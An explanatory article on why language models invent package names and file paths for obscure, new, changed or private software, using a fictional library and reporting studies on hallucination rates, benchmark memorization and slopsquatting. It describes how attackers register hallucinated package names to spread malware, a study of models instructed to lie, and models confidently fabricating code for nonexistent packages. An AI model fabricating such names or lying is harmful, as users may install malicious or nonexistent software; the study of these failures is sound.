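# Why AI models invent names and file locations in software projects they do not know

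## What a language model can know about a software project

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Programmers ask such models which package to install, which function to call and which file to open. A model's training text covers famous software many times over. But when the software is obscure, new, recently changed or private, the model often gives a name or location that looks right but does not exist, instead of answering "I don't know". These errors are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The plausibility matters as much as the falsehood because programmers would not install a package whose name was obvious nonsense.

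### Where the answers come from

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer with tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of p(xᵢ | question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over all n tokens. This calculation does not include a check that a name is real. After `pip install`, the command that installs Python software, a name is by far the most likely continuation, even if the model has not learned the right one.

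The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI points out, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users, says that the facts a model can recite "emerged as a side-effect of learning to predict text".

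Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues documents but is not very good at answering questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses chosen examples and often human rankings of competing answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Post-training also aims to remove false answers and removes some of them, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists in the best models.

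Kalai and colleagues also explain which errors to expect from pretraining. A model learns grammar and spelling because they follow regularities that recur throughout the text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never will tend to get it wrong, even if every sentence in the training text was true. Software projects contain both kinds of information, such as the regular syntax of an install command and the arbitrary package name at the end of it.

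Whatever a language model remembers about a software project is in its weights, which stay fixed after training. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) describes how training text mixes code and documentation from many releases of the same software, and how training compresses all of it into a single set of weights with no explicit mechanism for keeping the releases apart.

The other source is the context, the text available to the model as it answers, including the question, any files or documentation, and search results. Anthropic compares it to working memory. The largest Claude models can take in up to a million tokens, enough for every file of a small project. But the context holds only what a person or a tool has put there. An agent, a model that can take actions such as opening files or searching the web, may read the right file before it answers and copy the answer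 from it. A model without the file has to rely on its weights.

The information in a model's weights can also conflict with its context. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models written descriptions of changes made to Python libraries after the models were trained, and asked for code that used the changed parts. Some of the code still followed the old usage. Giving a model the right text therefore helps, but it doesn't always override what the model learned in training.

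### A small library as an example

A repository is the collection of files that makes up a project, usually with a record of past changes. A file path gives a file's place in the repository, so `src/retry.py` means the file `retry.py` in the folder `src`. A package is software in a form that one command can install. The command fetches the package from a registry, a public list such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A library is software that other programs use through its API (application programming interface), which is the set of functions, names and options it provides. Developers publish a library in numbered versions, and each new version may change any part of the API.

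A software project may have three names: the one on its web page, the one in the install command, and the one a programmer writes in code to load it. They usually match, but the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* describes this as "only a convention", which PyPI does not enforce. For example, the image library Pillow installs as `Pillow` and loads as `PIL`, because it began as a copy of an older library and kept that library's name in code for its users' convenience. The guide warns against installing `foo` merely because some code loads `foo`, since the package with that name may be a different one, possibly malicious.

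Pellwire, a made-up example, is a small public Python library that sends requests to web services and retries failed requests after a short wait. Its web page and repository use the name Pellwire, but its install command is `pip install pwire-http`, simply because its author liked that name, and PyPI has no package named `pellwire`. The length of the wait, called the retry delay, is set in `src/net/policy.py` because the author regarded retrying as one network policy among several. Most programmers would look for it in `src/retry.py`, which does not exist in Pellwire.

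Suppose a programmer asks a model that cannot see Pellwire's files which package to install and which file sets the retry delay. The correct answers are `pwire-http` and `policy.py`, but the model cannot work out either name from the question or from general knowledge about retrying. The obvious answers, `pip install pellwire` and `src/retry.py`, are wrong here, although they are good guesses because they would be right for a great many libraries.

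### Five kinds of unfamiliar project

Both the reason the model lacks the answer and the kind of mistake it is likely to make depend on the project's history. Suppose first that Pellwire had been public for years before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The correct install command may then have been in the training text, perhaps on a single page. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, lists such "long-tail" knowledge as one source of hallucination, along with knowledge that was never in the data. The model may have learned the command too weakly to override the pattern set by thousands of libraries whose install name matches the project name. It is then likely to give a conventional name instead of the unusual correct one, or a detail from a better-known library of the same sort.

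If Pellwire came out after the cutoff, the model's training data contains nothing about it. The model has only the name in the question and a general sense of how Python libraries look, so everything specific in its answer is guesswork. In practice, the cutoff is blurred. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a benchmark on how code models learn new APIs, keeps some functions that appeared before a model's nominal cutoff because the model still has trouble with them. This suggests that release dates alone miss some of the gaps in what a model has learned.

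A model can make a different mistake when a project has changed since the cutoff. Suppose Pellwire really did keep its delay in `src/retry.py` until version 2 moved it. The model would then answer with a file that it remembers correctly but that no longer exists. Such changes are routine. In the three Python libraries that Cipollone and colleagues tracked (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy), between 33% and 71% of the functions and other API entries appeared, disappeared or changed form over the versions they covered. The 270 updates that Ashik and colleagues collected consist of 45 removals or deprecations (official notices that a function will be removed), 128 modifications and 97 additions. A model can give a wrong answer from a once-correct memory after a removal or modification, and it has no memory of an addition.

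Changes made before the cutoff can also cause trouble. Training data may contain code for both old and new versions, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes, and a model can keep recommending the old usage even though its data also included the new one.

If Pellwire were a private project on a company's internal servers, the model would know as little about it as about a library released yesterday, but waiting for a newer model would not usually help. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes private libraries as "often invisible during pretraining", and public code seldom shows anyone using them. *Learning from Execution* (2026) adds that a list of the available functions is not enough for writing working code against such a library, because the programmer also has to know the constraints on each function and how the functions fit together. A model that was not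 trained on the library will tend to fill in all of this from public libraries that do similar jobs. The resulting errors are worst when the company has its own conventions for names and folders.

Last, the project may not exist. A user may misremember a name, or copy one from an earlier hallucination, and ask how to use it. In the other four cases a lucky guess could be right, but here the only correct reply is that the project does not exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that nobody has published, and 16 of them went along with the request. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. Models also do this outside code. Bang and colleagues give the example of a question about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and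 a reply that praises its unique collections of novels. A software package that does not exist today may also exist tomorrow, because anyone can register an unused name, including someone who hopes that programmers will install the package on a model's advice.

A model that cannot see the files gets the same two questions in all five cases. Their wording does not indicate whether Pellwire is old, new, altered, private or imaginary, and the programmer who asks them may not know.

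### Fabrications, stale answers, lies and bugs

OpenAI's definition of hallucination covers every plausible falsehood, so it is useful to distinguish two kinds. A fabrication names something that does not exist, such as a package, a function or a file. `pip install pellwire` is an example. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, the replies were also fabrications: one chatbot answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and another described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. A stale answer was true of an earlier version of a project but is no longer true. The path `src/retry.py` is a fabrication if Pellwire never had that file, but a stale answer if version 1 had it and the current version does not.

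A hallucination can also name something real but be wrong about it, as when a model places the retry delay in a Pellwire file that exists but has nothing to do with retrying. Cipollone and colleagues score these errors separately, marking a function name as "Unknown" if it has never appeared in any version they examined, "Anachronistic" if it belongs to a version other than the requested one, and "Invalid" if it exists in the right version but is not the function the task calls for. On the well-known libraries they tested, the models mostly picked the wrong real function and seldom invented one. That result may not carry over to a library like Pellwire, where a model has far fewer real names to confuse.

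Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to include stale answers. Bang and colleagues exclude them, reserving the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the context. In their example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. The answer is false but consistent with the model's training data. This distinction makes sense for testing models, since a model can hardly be blamed for not knowing about events after its cutoff. The broader definition is more practical for a programmer, who ends up in the wrong file either way. A separate label for stale answers is still useful, because they come from information that was once correct, while a fabrication may not come from anything the model remembers.

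A model can invent names and file paths without intending to deceive. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define hallucinations as unintentional falsehoods and lying as knowingly producing a falsehood to achieve some other goal. Their experiments suggest that the two also differ inside the model. Working mainly with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they told it to lie on questions it otherwise almost always got right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, the false answers fell to the ordinary rate of hallucination. Because they mainly studied one small model that was mostly lying on instruction, the results don't prove that larger models never deceive anyone about a file path. But a wrong path isn't evidence of deceit, since guessing is enough to explain it.

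Dasu and colleagues distinguish an ordinary bug from a hallucination by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. A sorting routine that stops one item too early has a bug, because the method is real and only the boundary needs fixing. Code that loads `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because that module does not exist and debugging cannot create it. For Pellwire, code that sets the delay to five minutes when the programmer wanted five seconds has a bug, while code that sets it through an invented function contains a hallucination. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) makes a similar distinction by comparing a syntax error to a grammatical mistake, which breaks the rules of the language without misstating any fact about the world. The distinction is less clear when a model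 chooses a function that exists but does not suit the job. Dasu and colleagues count that as a hallucination only when the model claims behavior that the function does not have.

Some writers would drop the word "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external cause, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the term for a false memory that a patient produces with no intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people understand it. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also favor the term, except when a model repeats an error in its training data. They call such a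 model misinformed.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" in a narrower technical sense, for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that the same question may get a different answer on the next try. A model that replies `src/retry.py` every time is not confabulating in this sense, because it is consistently applying a convention that the project does not follow.

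## Invented names: packages and functions that do not exist

Dasu and colleagues' debugger test is to check whether a repair would have to change what the code refers to. This settles simple cases quickly, but anyone counting invented names across thousands of answers also has to decide less obvious cases, and those decisions can greatly change the measured rate.

### Hard cases for the debugger test

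A model can name the right package and still hallucinate, either by inventing a function or by passing an invented option to a real one. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* counts both as hallucinations, along with Python type errors, in which code passes a library the wrong kind of value. Type errors are less clearly hallucinations, since a programmer can often fix them by converting the value without changing the call. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which describes a tool for checking code that moves from one API to another, reports that an invented method can have the same name as a real one and differ only in its parameters, so a search for the name finds a match despite the error.

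A package's import name can differ from its install name. Code that loads `PIL` is correct if Pillow is installed, but an install command that uses an import name may fetch a different package. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) therefore ignores a name that appears only in import statements if it loads a known real package, but still treats a name as suspect if it appears even once in an install command. When he rechecked his data under this rule, import names accounted for the largest correction for every model he had tested.

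A careless count of invented packages can include modules that come with the programming language and need no install command. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and reports a hallucination rate for Python packages of 24.7% when these built-in modules are counted as real and 32.3% when they are counted as invented.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave six models 2,794 coding tasks and looked up every crate, or Rust package, that the resulting code referred to. They flagged 22% of the references. But about 45% of the flagged names were real modules that the model had treated as separate crates, mostly parts of Rust's standard library without their usual prefix. A debugger can add the prefix without changing which module the code refers to, so these are bugs by Dasu and colleagues'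 test. Five of the ten most frequent names also look like ordinary Rust types with a stray letter in front, perhaps left over from a tab character, which would be a fault in the counting. The rate of invented crates is therefore probably well below 22%.

The last hard case is an invented name that matches somebody else's package. Dasu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a Python package for reading oscilloscope recordings, but the PyPI package of that name is a machine-learning tool from 2015. The recommendation is a hallucination because a debugger would have to replace it, though it is not strictly a fabrication because the package exists. Such errors may be fairly common. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that also looks at a package's name and registry details, and half of the hallucinations it flagged were packages that already existed on PyPI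 as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Some of their examples are the names programmers use to import famous libraries. Registry checks that only test whether a name exists, and studies that rely on them, miss these errors.

### Requests that no code can satisfy

On an ordinary programming task, an automatic test cannot distinguish a bug from a fabrication, because both make the code fail. Dasu and colleagues avoided this problem by writing 270 requests that have no correct solution, so any code offered as a solution had to rest on something false. Some requests are for something theoretically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. Others involve a plausible package, compiler option or library version that does not exist. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries requested in the wrong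 language, textbook problems with a twist, and open tasks with no false names. The researchers attached a note to each request explaining why it could not be met.

They also wrote 91 solvable requests as controls, each by slightly editing an impossible one. For example, they replaced a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refused everything would do well on the impossible requests but fail the controls. They gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. This produced 6,137 responses in six programming languages.

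The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the other 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they could probably have refused far more often before they began to turn away legitimate work. The worst model, CodeLlama 7B, hallucinated on 90% of the impossible requests and the best, MiniMax-M3, on 23%. Models that did badly on impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on solvable ones, which suggests that the test measures more than susceptibility to trick questions.

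Larger models hallucinated less often, but how much less depended on what was wrong with the request. The table shows the share of responses in which Dasu and colleagues found a hallucination.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters or fewer (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
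| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks and lectures repeatedly explain well-known impossibility results, so a larger model can learn them and recognize them in new wording. No comparable text lists the packages that nobody has published. A model can only infer that a package does not exist from the absence of its name in the training data, but the names of many real packages are absent too.

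The size comparison has some weaknesses. For plausible nonexistent things, the link with size just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the researchers treat it as a weak trend. They also ran the 12 smaller models with their weights rounded to save memory and the five largest at full precision, so the groups differ in more than size. Two models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, offer a cleaner comparison. Both hallucinated on 46% of all impossible requests, and on plausible nonexistent things the rate was 80% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, accepted all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

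MiniMax-M3 was the exception, with a rate of 31% on plausible nonexistent things. It reasons at length before it answers, and on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable, it used up its allowance of 16,384 tokens without producing an answer. Five of those requests still had no answer after the researchers raised the allowance to 131,072. Reasoning first does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which also reasons first, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which does not.

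Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Models accepted misspelled package names only 14% of the time, but they accepted correctly spelled fictional npm packages 94% of the time. A model can correct a misspelling to a similar name it has seen often, but a fictional name with normal spelling has no similar name to correct it to, and nothing about it looks wrong.

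Hallucination rates also varied with phrasing. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation and 63% of those presented as part of modernizing a service. The rate was 44% for requests that began "Quick question" and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline or instructions from a boss fell in between, so pressure does not seem to be the cause. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to go along with work that sounds already approved. However, each request appeared in only one phrasing, so differences between the requests themselves could affect the comparison. The 21-point gap between documentation requests and the two question-like phrasings has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points.

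### How the false answers look

Dasu and colleagues sort the hallucinated responses into four behaviors. Suppose a user asks for code that uses the nonexistent package `pellwire`. In confident fabrication (66% of hallucinations), the model writes complete code for `pellwire` with no warning. In hedged compliance (19%), it warns that the package may not exist and then writes the code anyway. In task substitution (13%), it solves a different problem or drops one of the conditions without saying so. In degenerate output (under 2%), it returns placeholders, repeated text or nothing.

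The confident answers often included details found in real documentation, such as version numbers and tables of common faults. MiniMax-M3 described one nonexistent package, supposedly for cleaning up unsafe web content, as a Microsoft product. A programmer who sees a familiar company's name has less reason to look the package up.

In hedged compliance, the model warns that a request looks suspect but answers it anyway. This accounted for 4% of hallucinations in the two weakest models and 29% in the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues take this as a sign that models first learn to flag a suspect request and only later learn to refuse it. The trend across all 17 models is weak (p = 0.06), but the hedged answers suggest that some of these failures are not simply gaps in knowledge.

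Most hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things would be discovered quickly. In 77% of cases, the code tries to install, load or call something that does not exist, so it fails before doing any harm, unless someone has since published a package under that name. In another 18%, the model wrote ordinary code that runs, but attached the fictional name to it in a comment or explanation. A programmer who tests that code will find that it works and may continue to believe that the feature exists.

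Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses with access to the note on each request. As a check, one of the researchers labeled 138 responses by hand. The model and the researcher agreed on 94% of outcomes but only 67% of behaviors, so the shares for the four behaviors are rough. The agreement on outcomes may also be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined every disagreement before finalizing the human labels.

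In most of the disagreements, the request was solvable and the model had invented a function in a real package. *Hallucination Inspector* found a similar weakness in a language model used as a judge, which missed eight real hallucinations in each of two sets of code changes. In one set, half of the changes it flagged as hallucinations were correct. When a language model does the grading, findings about invented packages are therefore more reliable than findings about invented functions.

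### Names that models invent unprompted

The 54% rate comes from requests designed to have no good answer, but programmers mostly ask for things that can be done. Raj and Sahu tested both kinds of request on small models that run on a user's own computer. Between 0% and 10% of routine requests led to a hallucinated package, compared with 40% to 73% of requests written to provoke one.

*We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, is the main baseline for spontaneous invention. It tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, which generated 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

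Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. About half of the prompts were programming questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. He collected 199,840 responses, extracted the package names and, in November, checked them against PyPI and npm. He counted a name as nonexistent only if two separate lookups failed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared dates so that a package published after the model had named it still counted as a hallucination.

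Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were hallucinations, depending on the model. Per response, the rate was 2.2% to 3.4%, because many responses mentioned no package. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention and the lowest per response, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code on 31.5% of the prompts.

Commercial models had therefore improved little in two years. The best had a rate of 3.59% in the 2024 study (GPT-4 Turbo) and 3.63% in 2026 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The large gap between open and commercial models has gone for DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%, but this leading open model does not represent the many smaller ones that people still run. Small differences between the two studies mean little, because Churilov checked names differently and the newer models may have trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025.

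Neither study looked specifically at unfamiliar projects, where the rates are probably higher. In Churilov's data, every model invented more names in response to prompts written by a language model than in response to Stack Overflow questions. He suggests that the synthetic prompts are less like the training text. In *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the software engineering researcher Michael Pradel says the chance of hallucination is "much, much bigger" for companies with private code.

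### Invented functions in real libraries

No public registry lists the functions of every library, so researchers usually study invented functions in a few well-known ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* reports nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses to Python tasks. The count includes type errors that may be ordinary bugs. The six models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, were mostly old or small, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

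Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models and found that each generation of GPT models invented fewer function names than the last. But the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, still invented names at a substantial rate.

Models were less reliable with parameters, the named inputs that a function accepts. When the researchers asked models to list all of a function's parameters from memory, between 7% and 42% of those listed, depending on the model and library, did not appear in any version examined. A few of these may have been valid, because some functions accept inputs missing from their official list. When the same models had to write a working call, they mostly left parameters out instead of inventing them. A request for full documentation may therefore produce more fabrications than a request for a line of code, since a model that must list every parameter cannot leave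 out those it has not learned.

### Python against JavaScript

The 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether models make more package errors in JavaScript or Python. Dasu and colleagues found that models accepted nonexistent JavaScript packages 94% of the time and nonexistent Python modules 63% of the time. In Churilov's data, all five models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones, at rates of 4.4% to 6.0% of mentions for Python and 1.7% to 2.9% for JavaScript.

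Both results can be right because they measure different abilities. Dasu and colleagues put a false name in the request and observed whether the model accepted it. An unfamiliar name is less suspicious in JavaScript because npm holds about 4.2 million names, compared with about 857,000 on PyPI, so a model is bound to have missed many real packages. Churilov let the model come up with a name itself. He suggests that this is harder in Python because package names follow several styles and often differ from the names used in code, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible but wrong name. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

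Spracklen and colleagues also let models choose their own names, and they found more hallucinations in JavaScript than in Python. Churilov used the same prompts and found the reverse. He proposes that newer models may have learned npm's naming habits better, but he has no direct evidence for this.

Neither 2026 study covers agents, which could look up a name before answering, or the newest closed models. Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and the five models Churilov tested had all been released by March 2026.

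### Why different models invent the same names

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in his data, but about 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. Five models from four companies would almost never invent the same name by chance, so something they have in common must lead them to it.

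Churilov suggests two causes. The first is that AI companies train on much the same public web pages. If tutorials and forum posts call a package by an informal name or by its import name, every model trained on those pages can learn the wrong name. The second is that models apply naming conventions too broadly. Code for the JavaScript framework Ember loads a module called `@ember/service`, which looks exactly like an npm package name. Ember supplies that module only inside its main package, so an install command for it fails, but a model that has learned how npm names usually work will produce the command anyway. `pip install pellwire` is the same kind of error.

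Zheng and colleagues found signs of both causes in Rust. More than one model produced 55% of the standard-library modules mistaken for packages, compared with 25% of the other invented names. Of the other invented names that appeared more than ten times, 39% clearly came from another programming language or system, such as Python or Windows. In a third of cases, the invented name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real package has. Zheng and colleagues also report that 86% of the invented names were within five letter changes of a real one, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so many names are registered that almost any short word is a few letters away from one of them. Churilov dropped a limit of two changes because even that matched 81 of his 104 names.

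Models also invent names when their output involves no randomness. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, always taking the most probable next token lowered the hallucination rate for Python only from 24.7% to 19.3%, so most of the wrong names were probably the model's best guess rather than a result of random sampling.

The evidence for shared training text is indirect, because companies do not publish their training data. In Churilov's results, the lists of invented names from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlapped less than those of most other pairs. This fits poorly with shared text as the cause, because two models from the same company might be expected to share the most. The greatest overlap was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, and Churilov could not tell whether common data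 or similar naming habits had caused it. Either way, a second model is a poor check on the first, because it is likely to give the same wrong answer for the most frequent invented names.

### Slopsquatting

Attackers can exploit invented package names, a practice called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the package names that do not exist and publishes malicious software under one of them. When a model later gives a programmer the same name, the install command puts the attacker's code on the programmer's computer instead of failing. Publishing costs nothing, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model use for his whole study,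 which gives an idea of what a search for names would cost. An attacker who picks a name that several companies' models invent can reach the users of all of them. Joseph Spracklen told UTSA (2025), the university where he led the 2024 study, that almost everyone his team talked to had come across an invented package but had never considered how someone could misuse it. Rust gives slightly more protection because the programmer must list a package in the project's settings, as well as name it in the code, to download it.

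Attackers do not seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov sent his list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, but the next day he accidentally put it in a public repository, where it stayed for six months. This let him compare the exposed names with the ones he had never published. By November 2026, someone had registered 1 of the 104 exposed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the study could only have detected a rise to about 10%.

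One of the 25 new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers from taking them, so a registration alone does not prove bad intent. Outsiders cannot register some of the invented names. PyPI prohibits some of them, and four of the 16 shared npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to the Ember project.

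More worryingly, the five models in his data still recommended at least 23 packages that had contained malware and that the registries had already removed.

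## Invented locations: file paths guessed from memory and convention

Anyone can look up a package name in a public registry, but no such list exists for file paths. Whether `src/retry.py` exists depends on one repository at one point in its history, and if the project is private, only people with access to it can check. A model that gives a path without seeing the files can draw only on its memory of that repository and on general conventions for laying out projects.

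### Two sources, one kind of answer

Training text often includes public repositories, so a model may have learned a famous project's paths from its files, or from bug reports and error messages that mention them. Models can store such paths in their weights. *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions about a project paired with the files that answer them. The trained model could then name files from memory. But on a few questions about PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, it named one file and missed all the others, which the researchers took as a sign of guessing.

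A model can use convention to guess a likely file path for a project that was never in its training data. Python programmers often keep code in a folder called `src` and tests in one called `tests`, and they tend to name a file after its job. The model can learn these habits from thousands of other projects.

Memory and convention both influence the path through the same token-by-token prediction. If Pellwire had been prominent in the training text, `net` would be likely after `src/`, and the model would probably give the correct path, `src/net/policy.py`. If the model had learned nothing about Pellwire, `retry` would be more likely, because many projects use that name for code that retries requests. A model with a partial memory might produce `net` from memory and fill in the rest by convention, which gives `src/net/retry.py`. All three paths look equally real, so a reader can't tell from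 the path alone how much came from memory.

Knowing whether the path is correct also doesn't show whether the model remembered it or guessed. If Pellwire's author had followed convention, a model with no memory of the project could have guessed correctly. A model can also give a wrong path from memory if the file has since moved.

Guessing a whole path is also harder than guessing one name, because every part has to be right. If a path has three parts and a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole path right about 51% of the time (0.8³).

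### Naming a file from a bug report

Most measurements of such guesses use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues that people have checked for quality. Normally, a model gets a copy of the repository and has to resolve the issue.

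In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the developers' own fix, so the right file name in the wrong folder did not count.

Some issues reveal the answer. For example, a user reporting a fault in scikit-learn may paste the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which names the folder. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated a filtered score, using only issues in which a simple automatic check found no file paths or import statements. The filter removed 27% of the Verified issues. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the ten models, taken from the paper's charts.

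| Source of the issues | All issues | Filtered issues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench issues (200) | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues from the SWE-bench projects (217) | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects (245) | 46–56% | 31–47% |
| Eleven C# projects (75) | 20–36% | 6–25% |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on Verified, at 76%. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on Python projects outside the benchmark, although its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus. These projects are also famous and include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

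Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized both particular SWE-bench issues and the repositories they came from. The evidence for memorized issues is stronger. If knowing the repositories were the main advantage, the models should have done better on newer issues from the same projects than on the outside projects, but they did about equally well on both. After filtering, o3 scored 50% on the newer issues and 47% on the outside projects. Much of the high score on Verified may therefore come from old issues whose fixes have been public for years. However, the newer issues could be harder, or the files could have moved since the models learned their locations.

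The filter rules out most copying from the issue text. Scores were similar on other SWE-bench issues, so unusually clear issues are unlikely to explain the Verified results. The C# projects had about as many files as the Verified ones (717 against 764 on average) and slightly longer issues, so neither size nor missing detail explains their low scores. But C# projects may be rarer in the training data, or their layouts may be harder to guess. The paper does not compare size or issue length for the outside Python projects.

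The test also cannot show whether a model found the right file through memory or convention. A class name in a bug report may lead to the right file because the model has learned where that class is, or because programmers often name files after the classes inside them. Because the prompt required a path, the scores measure how good the guesses are, not how often a model would guess if it could decline to answer.

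### What a list of files adds

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports a similar test on two older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the models could name several files. In a second condition, they also received a list of all the repository's file paths, but not the files' contents. The table shows how often they named at least one correct file.

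| Source of the issues | Issue text only | Issue text and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71–73% | 82–84% |
| BeetleBox (five other popular projects) | 43–45% | 60–69% |
| SWE-rebench (issues from 2025) | 30–39% | 70–87% |

On SWE-rebench, the models could often pick out the right file from a list of file names but could not produce the name themselves. The list helped much less on SWE-bench Verified, probably because the models had already memorized many of the paths.

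Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that the models had seen the Verified issues in training. They particularly emphasize how often a model named every file in the fix. Without the list, models did this 63–65% of the time on Verified and at most 19% of the time on the other benchmarks. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of memory, because naming every file is easier when the fix changes only one. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), more than 80% of Verified issues require changes to only one file, and Prathifkumar and colleagues do not give the figure for the other benchmarks.

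Accuracy also varies between projects within SWE-bench. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified issues without access to the repository and with file paths masked. The model's first choice was still right about 58% of the time. Accuracy was 88% for the web library requests (8 issues), 85% for scikit-learn (32 issues) and 64% for Django (231 issues), but only 33% for the code checker pylint (10 issues). The researchers read 50 of the correct answers and found that the model had relied on well-known function names and on error messages that occur in only one part of a project. Such clues are less useful in a little-known project, because the model has not learned which file they belong to.

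### No measurement for little-known projects
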